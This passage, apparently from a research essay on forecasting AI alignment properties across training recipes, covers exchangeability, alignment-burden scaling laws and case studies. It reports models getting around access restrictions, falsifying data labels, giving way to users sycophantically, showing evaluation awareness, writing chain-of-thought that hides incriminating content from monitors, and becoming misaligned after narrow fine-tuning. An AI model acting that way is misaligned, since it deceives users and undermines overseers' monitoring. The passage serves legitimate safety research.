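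Anyone who gives a narrow forecast for recipe C must therefore rely on a prior. Suppose one forecaster assumes that τ is 10 points and another assumes 40. The first gets an interval of 37.5 ± 24 and the second 37.5 ± 96, which again covers every possible rate. The observed gap of 25 points between recipes A and B is almost equally probable under both assumptions (the ratio is 1.1 to 1 in favour of 40), so the measurements can't settle which forecaster is right.

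The model also assumes that recipe C has the same slope as the other two. Both measured slopes are 5, so their standard deviation is zero, and the formula above would give a zero-width interval for the third slope. Two recipes are too few to justify that confidence. If recipe C's slope were −5, the central forecast would drop from 37.5 percent to below zero.

### Exchangeability

The hierarchical model assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, the forecaster has no reason to treat any case differently from the others. Formally, reordering the cases doesn't change the probability of a set of results. For three recipes, the forecaster must consider "A fails, B and C pass" as probable as "C fails, A and B pass".

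The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced the idea in its modern form, and Fortini and Petrone (2024) count him among the founders of the approach to statistics that starts from prediction. He proved that if someone regards an endless series of pass-or-fail results as exchangeable, their forecasts are the same as if every case failed independently at one fixed but unknown rate θ. The probability of a particular sequence with *k* failures in *n* cases is then

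∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ *p*(θ) dθ,

where *p*(θ) describes what the forecaster initially believes about the rate. Each result is evidence about θ, and θ is what connects the old cases to the new one.

Lindley and Novick (1981) describe statistical inference in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* as moving from a population or sample to a new individual. They hold that either exchangeability or R. A. Fisher's concept of a subpopulation can justify this step. On this view, choosing a reference class means deciding which cases the new one is exchangeable with.

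In *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, addresses the common misunderstanding that exchangeable cases must be identical. In 1972, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned whether anyone could realistically treat schools as exchangeable when records showed that they differed widely. Gelman replies that a statistician who knows of a relevant difference, such as the schools' previous results, can add it to the model as a predictor.

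A predictor helps only if it varies among the measured cases. If recipe C includes long reinforcement learning and recipes A and B do not, the forecaster can add a term for its effect but cannot estimate the size of that term from the six models.

A reader commenting on *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* argued that exchangeability is a choice about which information to use. This is the reference class problem in statistical terms. He would treat a clinical trial as exchangeable with every trial in its database, but once he knew it was a phase 2 trial, he would treat it as exchangeable only with other phase 2 trials.

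Another commenter warned that someone who fully commits to exchangeability can never learn that it was a mistake. He compared two sequences of 24 results, each with 12 ones and 12 zeros. The ones and zeros are scattered in the first sequence, while the second has three zeros, then twelve ones, then nine zeros. If these were models in order of release, with 1 for a failure, most people would suspect that something had changed during the second sequence, perhaps the training recipe, and would expect the next model to pass. A forecaster fully committed to exchangeability must give the same forecast for both, such as 50 percent. The commenter advised starting with exchangeability if there is no reason to doubt it and dropping it when the results provide one.

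### Why more sizes don't help

Testing more sizes of recipes A and B would not narrow the forecast for recipe C. Their results already lie exactly on two lines, so testing thirty more sizes of each would give the same starting rates, 30 and 5 percent, and the same interval of ±275 points. If the measurements were noisy, extra sizes would make each line more accurate but wouldn't show how much a third recipe differs from the first two.

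More recipes do help. The next table assumes that the standard deviation between recipes stays at 17.7 points as testers add new ones.

| Recipes measured | 95% interval for a new recipe |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±275 points |
| 3 | ±88 |
| 5 | ±54 |
| 10 | ±42 |
| 30 | ±37 |
| No limit | ±35 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few additions. The interval never gets narrower than ±35 points, because recipes differ by that much in this example. To narrow it further, a forecaster has to learn why they differ. The recipes also need to be separate cases, so ten variants trained from one checkpoint don't count as ten.

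Testing recipe C itself, even once, can help more than any number of other recipes. *Partial pooling* combines the new result with the average of the others, giving the new result a weight of

τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where σ is the measurement error. Suppose a small model made by recipe C has a measured failure rate of 40 percent at 1 billion parameters, with an error of 5 points, and the average for recipes is 17.5 percent. If τ is 17.7, the new result gets 93 percent of the weight and the estimate is 38 percent. If recipes hardly differ and τ is only 2, the result gets 14 percent of the weight and the estimate is 21 percent, because a measurement so far from the average is then more likely to be an error.

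### How researchers treat model families

Researchers studying real models also have to choose between fitting one line and fitting many. According to *Sloth* (2024), which predicts benchmark scores across model families, some earlier scaling laws used the same coefficients for every family. Others used separate coefficients for each family, which often left only three to five models to fit each law.

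Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, take a middle course. They describe a model's abilities as

θ = α + βᵀ*x*,

where α is a random variable for the family, *x* contains the model's size and amount of training data, and β is the same for all families. This has the same structure as the model for recipe C, with different starting levels and a common effect of size. Their data cover 285 models from 170 families, fewer than two models per family on average. Their proof that the method finds the right parameters lets the number of families grow without limit while the number of models in each stays fixed, so the theory too gains its accuracy from more families.

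They count Llama 3 and its instruction-trained version as two families because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. They also caution that their families are a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families. Nearly all of their 12 benchmarks measure capabilities, so their results are only indirect evidence about alignment properties.

Even for capabilities, a common slope may describe different model families poorly. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found dramatic differences between families in all five parameters of a standard scaling law, including those for how fast performance improves with size and data. But with the size parameters taken from earlier work and the rest estimated for each family, a single training run in a new family was sometimes enough for an accurate prediction. If the borrowed slope of 5 points per tenfold increase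 in size were right for recipe C, a failure rate of 22 percent at 10 billion parameters would imply 37 percent at 10,000 billion. An error of one point in the slope would change that forecast by three points.

Pooling a handful of models can also make a forecast depend on which ones the researchers were able to test. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied why small models working as agents repeat a tool call that has just failed. In each family, the problem was milder in the larger model in both test environments. A line fitted to all six models predicted the size at which the trend would cross a threshold. Refitting it with one model left out at a time gave sizes ranging from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters. The researchers published the predicted size to argue against it, and based their claim about size on the comparisons within families.

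In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), the accuracy of the model families differed by about 18 percentage points when they had no reference material to consult. Because the families differed in architecture and alignment training, the paper likewise describes its trends as associations, not as effects of scale alone.

### The Moral Machine study

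The example of recipes A and B has a close counterpart in research on moral judgement. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave such dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Most configurations answered 10,000 dilemmas, and those using extended reasoning answered 5,000.

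For each of nine factors, such as age or the number of people at risk, Takemoto calculated how much changing that factor altered a model's choices. He measured alignment as the distance *D* between the model's nine numbers and the corresponding human numbers. A smaller *D* means closer agreement with an average of mostly Western participants, and a model could be close to that average for good or bad reasons.

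Across all 75 configurations, the distance fell with size *S* as

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10 ± 0.01),

so a model ten times larger was about 21 percent closer to the human answers. Size explained half of the variance.

To check that this was more than a difference between developers, Takemoto treated model family as a random effect, giving each family its own starting level and slope. The overall slope was still negative, at −0.12, after also adjusting for release date and extended reasoning. The families were DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other", which must include the remaining models, including GPT, Claude and Mistral. The sizes of proprietary models were estimates from the literature.

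Five groups are too few for this analysis to measure the variation between families well. The estimated standard deviation of the slope ranged from 0.005 to 0.017, depending on which other factors the analysis included. In the final version, the estimated correlation between families' starting levels and their slopes was exactly −1.00, which usually means that there are too few groups to estimate the two kinds of variation separately. If the true standard deviation is 0.017, a new family's slope would probably be between about −0.18 and −0.06, so larger models would still do better. That range assumes that the new family is exchangeable with these five, one of which is a mixture of several developers' models.

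Each family had between 8 and 19 models, and Takemoto notes that the power to detect a trend within a family varied. Some of the models were successive versions of one model, or the same model with extended reasoning switched on and off, so there were fewer independent cases than models. The trends within families were mostly negative, so the overall trend is unlikely to be a simple case of Simpson's paradox.

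The choice of class still matters for the forecast. On the final estimates, the slope was −0.120 for standard models but only −0.063 for models with extended reasoning. The reasoning models started out closer to human judgements, and extended reasoning helped small models most. If both lines are extended, they meet at about 550 billion parameters, and beyond that the reasoning models would be further from human judgements than standard models of the same size. The estimates are too uncertain to make that a serious prediction, but using one class to forecast the other would still get the rate of improvement wrong by a factor of about two.

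In a related study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. They also treated family as a random effect and found no variation between families, but they considered this only suggestive because there were just four families. Violation rates did differ greatly between proprietary models, with a median of 23.7 percent, and open-weight models, with a median of 72.8 percent. Release date was related to the violation rate among the open-weight models, whereas it added nothing to the Moral Machine analysis, in which 95 percent of the models came from 2024 and 2025.

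### Canale's measure of alignment burden

Even a single model family can support different predictions, depending on what researchers measure. Canale measured how much work it takes to correct a problem, in addition to how common the problem is. The *alignment burden* for a risk *r* is the amount of a stated resource, such as compute, that a stated training method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a safety target. Canale models it as

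*B*ᵣ(*N*) = *a*ᵣ*N*^αᵣ,

where *N* stands for the model's capability, in this case its number of parameters. If the exponent αᵣ is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than a budget proportional to model size, and Canale says that scaling helps. If it is above 1, the burden eventually exceeds any such budget.

The pilot used the Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range. Canale preregistered the analysis plan and decision rule. Each run used LoRA to correct a released model and measured how many examples it took to reach the target without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test. "Stated dispositions" are the model's answers to questions about topics such as seeking power or accepting correction.

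| Risk | Target | Exponent for compute | Growth in burden over the 144-fold range | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | 0.8 times | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | At most 5% | 0.48 | 11 times | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | At most 55% agreement | 0.89 | 83 times | Undetermined |

The result for sycophancy is undetermined because the interval for its exponent, 0.52 to 1.27, includes values on both sides of 1. Including the two repeat runs at the largest size lowered the exponent to 0.83 but did not establish whether it is above or below 1. Before correction, the larger models were much more sycophantic, so a forecast of the uncorrected rate would be pessimistic about larger models. However, the resources needed to correct sycophancy appear to grow roughly in proportion to model size, or a little more slowly.

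The result for false answers depends partly on the target. Larger models start closer to the 10 percent target, so they have less to correct. Canale also asked how much training would instead halve each model's own starting rate. With this target the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way, and the classification became undetermined.

The prediction also depends on where in the size range the slope is measured. For stated dispositions, the exponent is 0.48 over the whole range, but a curve fitted to the same results has a slope of about 0.99 at 72 billion parameters. At ten times that size, the burden would be about 3 times as large using the first figure and about 10 times as large using the second. Canale did not preregister these later checks, and the slope at the top of the range is uncertain, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33.

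A mathematical result in the same paper explains how such a difference can arise. Suppose the total burden is a sum of several power laws with different exponents. The slope at any size is then an average of those exponents, weighted by each part's share of the burden, and

dα/d ln *N* = Var(α) ≥ 0,

where the variance uses the same weights. As models grow, the parts with larger exponents take up more of the total, so the slope rises, and a line fitted to small models underestimates the burden of large ones.

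In an invented example, a common problem costs 99 units at 1 billion parameters and grows as *N*^0.3, where *N* is the number of parameters, while a rare problem costs 1 unit and grows as *N*^1.3. The total cost is 100 units at 1 billion parameters, 217 at 10 billion and 792 at 100 billion. A power law fitted to these three points has an exponent of 0.45, which suggests that scaling helps because cost grows more slowly than model size. It predicts a cost of about 5,800 units at 10 trillion parameters. The true total at that size is about 160,000 units, nearly all of it from the rare problem, which made up only 1 percent of the total at 1 billion.

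The proof requires every part to be positive and to keep a fixed exponent. If some problems level off or disappear in larger models, a fit to small models can overestimate the burden instead. The proof also assumes that the recipe and method stay the same. In Canale's separate analysis of small Pythia text classifiers, the compute needed to make them resistant to an attack grew as *N*^0.60 when the classifiers were trained against that attack. When they were trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

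Canale repeated the tests for false answers and stated dispositions on five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for stated dispositions, and both risks again met the rule for "scaling helps". The result for stated dispositions depends on the smallest model, without which the exponent is 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20. Canale did not repeat the sycophancy test, because only three of the five models passed the initial screening.

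This replication helps, but it adds only one recipe, from the same developer. Over the matching range of sizes, the exponents for stated dispositions were 0.43 in Qwen2.5 and 0.30 in Qwen3. The formula used for recipe C gives a 95 percent interval for a third family's exponent of about −1.1 to 1.8, which includes both of Canale's opposite regimes. The paper is also a single-author preprint that tests one correction method per risk on two-choice questions. So other researchers would need to repeat the work with families from several developers before anyone could use its exponents to forecast a model built by a new recipe.

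## Which alignment findings held when the recipe changed?

Besides fitting trends to test scores, researchers can check how earlier projections turned out. Several well-known alignment findings came from models made with one recipe, and later studies measured the same or a similar property in models made with another. In the cases below, the broad class is roughly "language models", and the narrow class is only those models made the same way as the ones first tested.

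### Truthfulness

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested GPT-3 and several other models of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover subjects such as health, law and finance. The best model was truthful on 58 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues thought this trend was to be expected if models learn false answers from their training text.

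A reader in 2021 who took all language models as the reference class would have predicted that much larger models would repeat even more misconceptions. Using a narrower class of models trained only to imitate web text, the reader would have predicted the same for later base models but had no basis for predicting how models trained in other ways would behave. Lin and colleagues leaned toward the narrower class, suggesting that fine-tuning with other objectives was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than scaling up alone.

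Both forecasts were wrong about the Qwen2.5 base models, whose share of false answers fell from 53 to 12 percent as their size increased. These models had no preference training, so a change of objective can't explain the reversal. The test format may explain some of it, because Canale asked models to choose between two answers, while the 2021 models wrote their own. A model may pick a true answer that it wouldn't have written. The pretraining text had also changed by 2024, and it may have included discussions of these misconceptions.

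In one study that Canale reviews, larger models were more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The trend therefore depended partly on the prompt, even before anyone changed the training.

Lin and colleagues were right that later training matters for TruthfulQA questions. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared base models with further-trained versions. The further training changed accuracy by up to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, but by only a few points on three other question sets.

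Recent frontier models also seem to make fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. But factual accuracy differs from honesty, which is whether a model says what it believes to be true. Canale's review includes a study in which accuracy rose with scale but honesty did not.

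### Sycophancy

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write a large set of behavioural tests. As *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts, they found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. The pretrained models already did this, and RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency.

A reader using the broad class would have expected every later assistant to agree with its users, and larger ones to agree more. The narrow class includes only Anthropic's own models, so it can't be used to forecast how other developers' models will behave. Many researchers preferred a third class, models with preference training, because human raters may reward agreement.

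Early follow-ups disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic. Yao and colleagues describe a 2023 study of Google's PaLM models that found sycophancy in base models with 62 billion parameters or more. Larger models were more sycophantic, and instruction training increased sycophancy further. That same year, a blogger called nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later, instruction-trained models clearly agreed with users.

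Yao and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. They gave 13 versions of models from five lineages multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence suggesting a wrong answer. They then separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far the suggestion moved it. If *p*₀ is a model's probability for an answer before the suggestion and *p* its probability afterwards, then

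gap₀ = log *p*₀(own answer) − log *p*₀(suggested answer),

push = gap₀ − [log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)].

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60 percent and the suggested one 20 percent. The gap is log 3, or about 1.1, so a push of 2 changes the answer. If later training raises the first probability to 97 percent and lowers the second to 1 percent, the gap is about 4.6, and the same push leaves the answer unchanged. The second model would look less sycophantic on a test that counts changed answers, even though the push was the same size.

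By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also ranked sources much as their descendants did. For example, a professor's statement usually influenced them more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons across five pairs of base and released models and four question sets, and the direction matched between the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. The size of the effect was less stable. In three lineages, later training increased the difference in effect between the strongest and weakest suggestions several-fold.

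The result was different when the models were challenged in conversation. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied that they didn't think the answer was right, without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest ones. A forecast from base models would therefore have correctly predicted the effect of claims in a prompt but greatly underestimated the effect of pushback.

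*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) complicates this account. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages on short stories about moral choices. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then compared how often the model changed it after an opposing opinion and after a neutral remark. In most lineages, the model already gave way to opposing opinions before post-training. Post-training then changed the average effect of an opposing opinion by a median of 11 percentage points across 29 lineages, increasing it in some and reducing it in others.

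The two studies may conflict less than they seem. A model may defend an answer it chose more firmly than one a researcher wrote for it, and moral verdicts differ from factual ones. "Base model" has also changed meaning since 2022, because developers now put instructions and conversations into earlier stages of training. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, soon after the developers introduced such data. Apertus v1 8B showed little effect until its first stage of post-training, when the effect rose from 10 to 27 points.

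Huang and Cai also tried to predict which questions the released Tülu-3 8B gives way on under pressure. They first accounted for how models behaved on each question without pressure. Using results from the model's own preference-training checkpoint then removed 85 percent of the remaining error, while using results from a sibling model, trained from the same base in a different way, removed 19 percent. Two models can therefore be equally sycophantic on average but give way on quite different questions. An auditor who used the sibling's results to choose which questions to examine would miss many of those on which the released model gives way.

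The trend with size also depends on the task. In Canale's review, one measure of sycophancy about images rose from 72.4 percent in Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 95.3 percent in the 72B version. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the opposite trend among small vision-language models scoring pictures of fantasy characters, with a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy. But it counted scores that the picture didn't support as sycophancy, which is rather different from agreeing with a user.

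A weak model may also seem independent because it can't make use of a bad suggestion. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) gave models maths questions with wrong hints. GPT-3.5 never followed the hints on the hard questions, but on easier ones its sycophancy rate was 24 to 32 percent. The paper also examined eight failures from a stronger model, which is a very small sample. In each, the model worked out the correct answer, wrote that the hint was wrong and then gave the hint as its answer.

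### The written chain of thought

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' answers depended on this reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same despite such changes, the reasoning probably isn't a faithful account of how the model reached the answer. On most of the tasks they studied, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

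A reader using the broad class, any model that writes out its reasoning, would have expected faithfulness to keep falling. The narrow class, chat models that wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to, offered no basis for a forecast about models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. One could argue either way about those models. Their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, which might make the written text matter more, but it doesn't directly reward honesty.

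By 2025, researchers were asking the more practical question of whether someone reading the chain of thought could spot misbehaviour. They call this *monitorability*. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described such monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a monitor the chain of thought, the model's actions or both, and recording how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information. The Stack quotes the system card as finding that a monitor with access to everything also did significantly worse at most output lengths.

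OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence. Forkast, a trade publication, puts the increase at 16.1 to 60.9 percent. This control increased especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in OpenAI's previous models. Those models came from the same developer and had the same broad type of training, but a reader who used them as the reference class would not have expected this change.

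The cause of the change in control is still unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a *looped transformer*, an architecture that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might take the technique further. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the change, and fairly confident that its grading did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI also found that the change went along with Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning.

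This last result is the closest to the 2023 finding. If a model can do a task without writing anything down, its written reasoning needn't have much to do with its answer. The system card suggests that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold. The trend that Lanham and colleagues reported seems to have continued, but nobody ran their tests on both generations, and monitorability is a different property from faithfulness.

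The fall in monitorability also makes Astra's better alignment scores harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor relied on the chain of thought, so some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less. That can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also did better on tests of its actions. On one test, it tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19 percent of runs, against 64 percent for its predecessor.

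### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, may behave differently than in ordinary use, and this affects every other measurement in this section. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied a reinforcement learning run and found that signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during the run.

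If the reference class is all models trained with reinforcement learning, the forecast is a similar rise in awareness at every developer. A narrower class of OpenAI's reasoning models supports that forecast only for the company's later models. Measurements of Astra fit the narrower forecast. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of awareness in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Apollo's tests, the rate was 41.1 percent for Astra and 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting.

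OpenAI also tracks how often models reason about how someone will grade, reward or monitor them. The rate rose slightly during Astra's training, though the amount varied by dataset, and in some tests Astra reasoned this way less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. So the upward trend held for evaluation awareness but not for every related measure. All these figures depend on what a model writes down, and Astra's reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's, so they could understate the change.

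The level of awareness was even harder to predict. Astra's rate ranged from 9.6 percent in the coding tasks to 50.6 percent in Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting. A forecast of 20.6 percent, carried forward from the earlier result, would have been too high for the coding tasks and far too low for Apollo's tests at that setting.

Apollo considers the evaluation awareness high enough to weaken its other findings. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo does not consider such low rates substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, both because of this awareness and because it had only a few days to test the model. However, when OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

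Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, also looked for a trend with model size, using a different measure. They tested whether a model's internal activity differs between test prompts and ordinary ones, scoring each prompt by how far the activity pointed along a direction that separates the two kinds in other examples. An *AUROC* of 0.5 means the scores separate the two kinds of prompt no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

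The study reported a power law across 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and proposed using it to forecast results for larger ones. The models came from four families, some of which contributed only one or two sizes. The study left out Qwen models because of their unusual results, possibly from earlier exposure to the test material. An appendix shows that they did not follow the trend.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, then measured more sizes within families and included Qwen.

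| Family and sizes, in billions of parameters | AUROC, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5: 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2: 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2: 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

None of the three shows a steady rise. When Manek asked the models to label each prompt as a test or ordinary use, the smallest Gemma model was right 77 percent of the time and the largest only 51 percent. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test material, although wider exposure to writing about AI testing remains possible. The original trend doesn't hold for open models in general, but it could still be real in the families where it was found, since Manek used Gemma 2 and the 2025 study used Gemma 3.

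### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Their best-known results came from eight questions they had picked out afterwards as interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that the misalignment rate was 20 percent on those questions and 6 percent on the 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

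*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* supports the more limited of two forecasts about whether narrow training on bad examples makes language models broadly misaligned. That forecast covered only GPT-4o and perhaps similar large models, while the other covered almost any language model. GPT-4o again became misaligned, with deception up by 23.1 percentage points. Among 12 open models trained on the same kind of code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Three others became misaligned in one run.

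A reader in early 2026 might therefore have narrowed the class to models above 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models, all with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and found large effects in several of them. They trained each model on 13 datasets in turn and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before the training and *r*′ the rate after it, their measure is

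Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

which is the share of the possible increase that actually happened. For example, a rise from 60 to 77 percent gives (0.77 − 0.60) / 0.40, or 0.425.

| Model | Average Δ over behaviours and datasets |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
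| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a general loss of ability, since it also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run could change the ranking.

The two studies agree better after accounting for training data. On Betley's eight questions, the eight models averaged a misalignment rate of zero after training on insecure code, much as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* would suggest for models of that size. The larger effects came from other data, such as examples of sycophancy and false claims. Insecure code still had some effect on the broader measure, including a 0.18 increase in discrimination. The threshold of 200 billion parameters may therefore apply only to one dataset and one measure.

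Smaller details of training can also affect whether models become misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping training early kept an average of 93 percent of the skill and avoided the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training, but found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data.

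The two most recent models in the table were the least affected, which might suggest that newer recipes resist the effect. But the same training procedure may have had less effect on what Qwen3.8-27B does. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which changed the attention weights in only 16 of this model's 64 layers because the other layers use a different mechanism.

### Could anyone have named the right class beforehand?

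| Finding | Later result | Class that would have given a good forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretrained models are less truthful | Reversed in Qwen2.5 | Unclear, since the data and the test both changed |
| Pretrained models defer to a user's claim | Held in five lineages | Models pretrained on human text |
| RLHF neither adds nor removes sycophancy | Mixed, with more giving way in conversation in some studies | Models with the same post-training |
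| More capable models have less faithful reasoning | Mixed, with a similar direction in Astra on different tests | Possibly models able to do the task without writing |
| Evaluation awareness rises during reinforcement learning | Held in direction at OpenAI | OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Evaluation awareness rises with size | Mixed, with a fall in Gemma 2 and no steady trend in Qwen 2.5 | Each family separately |
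| Narrow bad training causes broad misalignment | Mixed | Models with the same further training, data and starting model |

A reader in 2022 had good reason to expect deference to persist, because the researchers had found it in pretrained models and later training starts from those models' weights. The same reader might also have seen that a conversation is a different case, because early base models had little training in acting as an assistant whose user objects. For evaluation awareness, anyone in 2025 could have made the simple forecast that later models from the same company would also show it.

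Having a plausible cause for a finding was not always enough to predict where it would hold. Lin and colleagues reasonably defined their class by the likely cause of their finding, but later models that still learned by imitating text showed the opposite trend. For emergent misalignment, researchers could not have known from the GPT-4o result alone how important the dataset was, and learned this only from experiments that varied the models and the data.

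Narrower reference classes weren't always better, either. A model's previous training stage was by far the best guide to which questions it would give way on, but OpenAI's earlier reasoning models were a poor guide to how Astra's control over its chain of thought would develop. The finding that models defer to a user's claim held across a very broad class.

The findings that held were about the direction of an effect or the order of a ranking. Base models and their descendants ranked sources similarly, although the effect was sometimes several times stronger in the descendants. Evaluation awareness rose again, but how far it rose depended heavily on the test. None of these results would have supported a forecast of a specific failure rate in a model trained with a new recipe.

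It's also easy to find a class that fits once the results are known. The last column of the table partly does this, and some of its entries are little more than descriptions of what happened. A fair test would use classes that someone wrote down before measuring the new models.

### Why these cases don't give a success rate

These cases are unrepresentative because they are well known. Researchers have more reason to publish a follow-up when an old result fails than when it holds, so stable findings may be missing. Developers have the opposite incentive with their own models, since a safety improvement is good news for them.

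The tests changed along with the models. Researchers in 2021 scored written answers, while Canale scored choices between two options. Studies of reasoning first measured faithfulness and later monitorability, and studies of evaluation awareness used both written statements and internal activity. When a result differs, the cause could be the recipe, the test or both. Only a few studies, such as those by Yao and colleagues and by Huang and Cai, apply the same test to successive stages of the same model.

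If we ignore all this and count two of the seven findings in the table as having held, a standard 95 percent interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 4 to 71 percent. Counting the finding about written reasoning as a third success moves the interval to about 10 to 82 percent. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the findings are not independent random draws. Several of the studies tested models from the same Qwen family, and two of the seven findings concern sycophancy. The counts would also change if the same histories were divided into five findings or twelve.

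## Do findings about language models bear on AI of a different design?

The cases so far compare one language model with another. Some people also want to project findings about language models to AI that could outperform humans at nearly everything and might not be a language model. Researchers call AI with broadly human-level ability *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and AI far beyond that level *superintelligence*. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so any forecast of its behaviour has to rely on evidence about something else. That could be language models, humans or game-playing programs, and the forecast depends on which one is used.

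### Humans as the reference class

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that present models are the wrong place to look:

1. The AI to worry about is one that can model the world, plan in secret and reflect on its own values, as people can.
2. The only known systems like that are humans and some human organisations.
3. People who find language models reassuring argue that the models have no such hidden planner inside.
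4. So findings about language models concern a different class and are little evidence about the dangerous one.

Nobody would study the scripted opponents in a 2000s video game to learn how a language model works, although people call both AI.

Ruthenis and the optimists largely agree about language models but draw different conclusions. Optimists expect language models to grow into AGI, and since language models don't plot against people, they conclude that AGI needn't either. Ruthenis thinks AGI would plot, and concludes that language models won't grow into AGI because they don't. More examples of well-behaved language models can't settle this, because both sides expect them.

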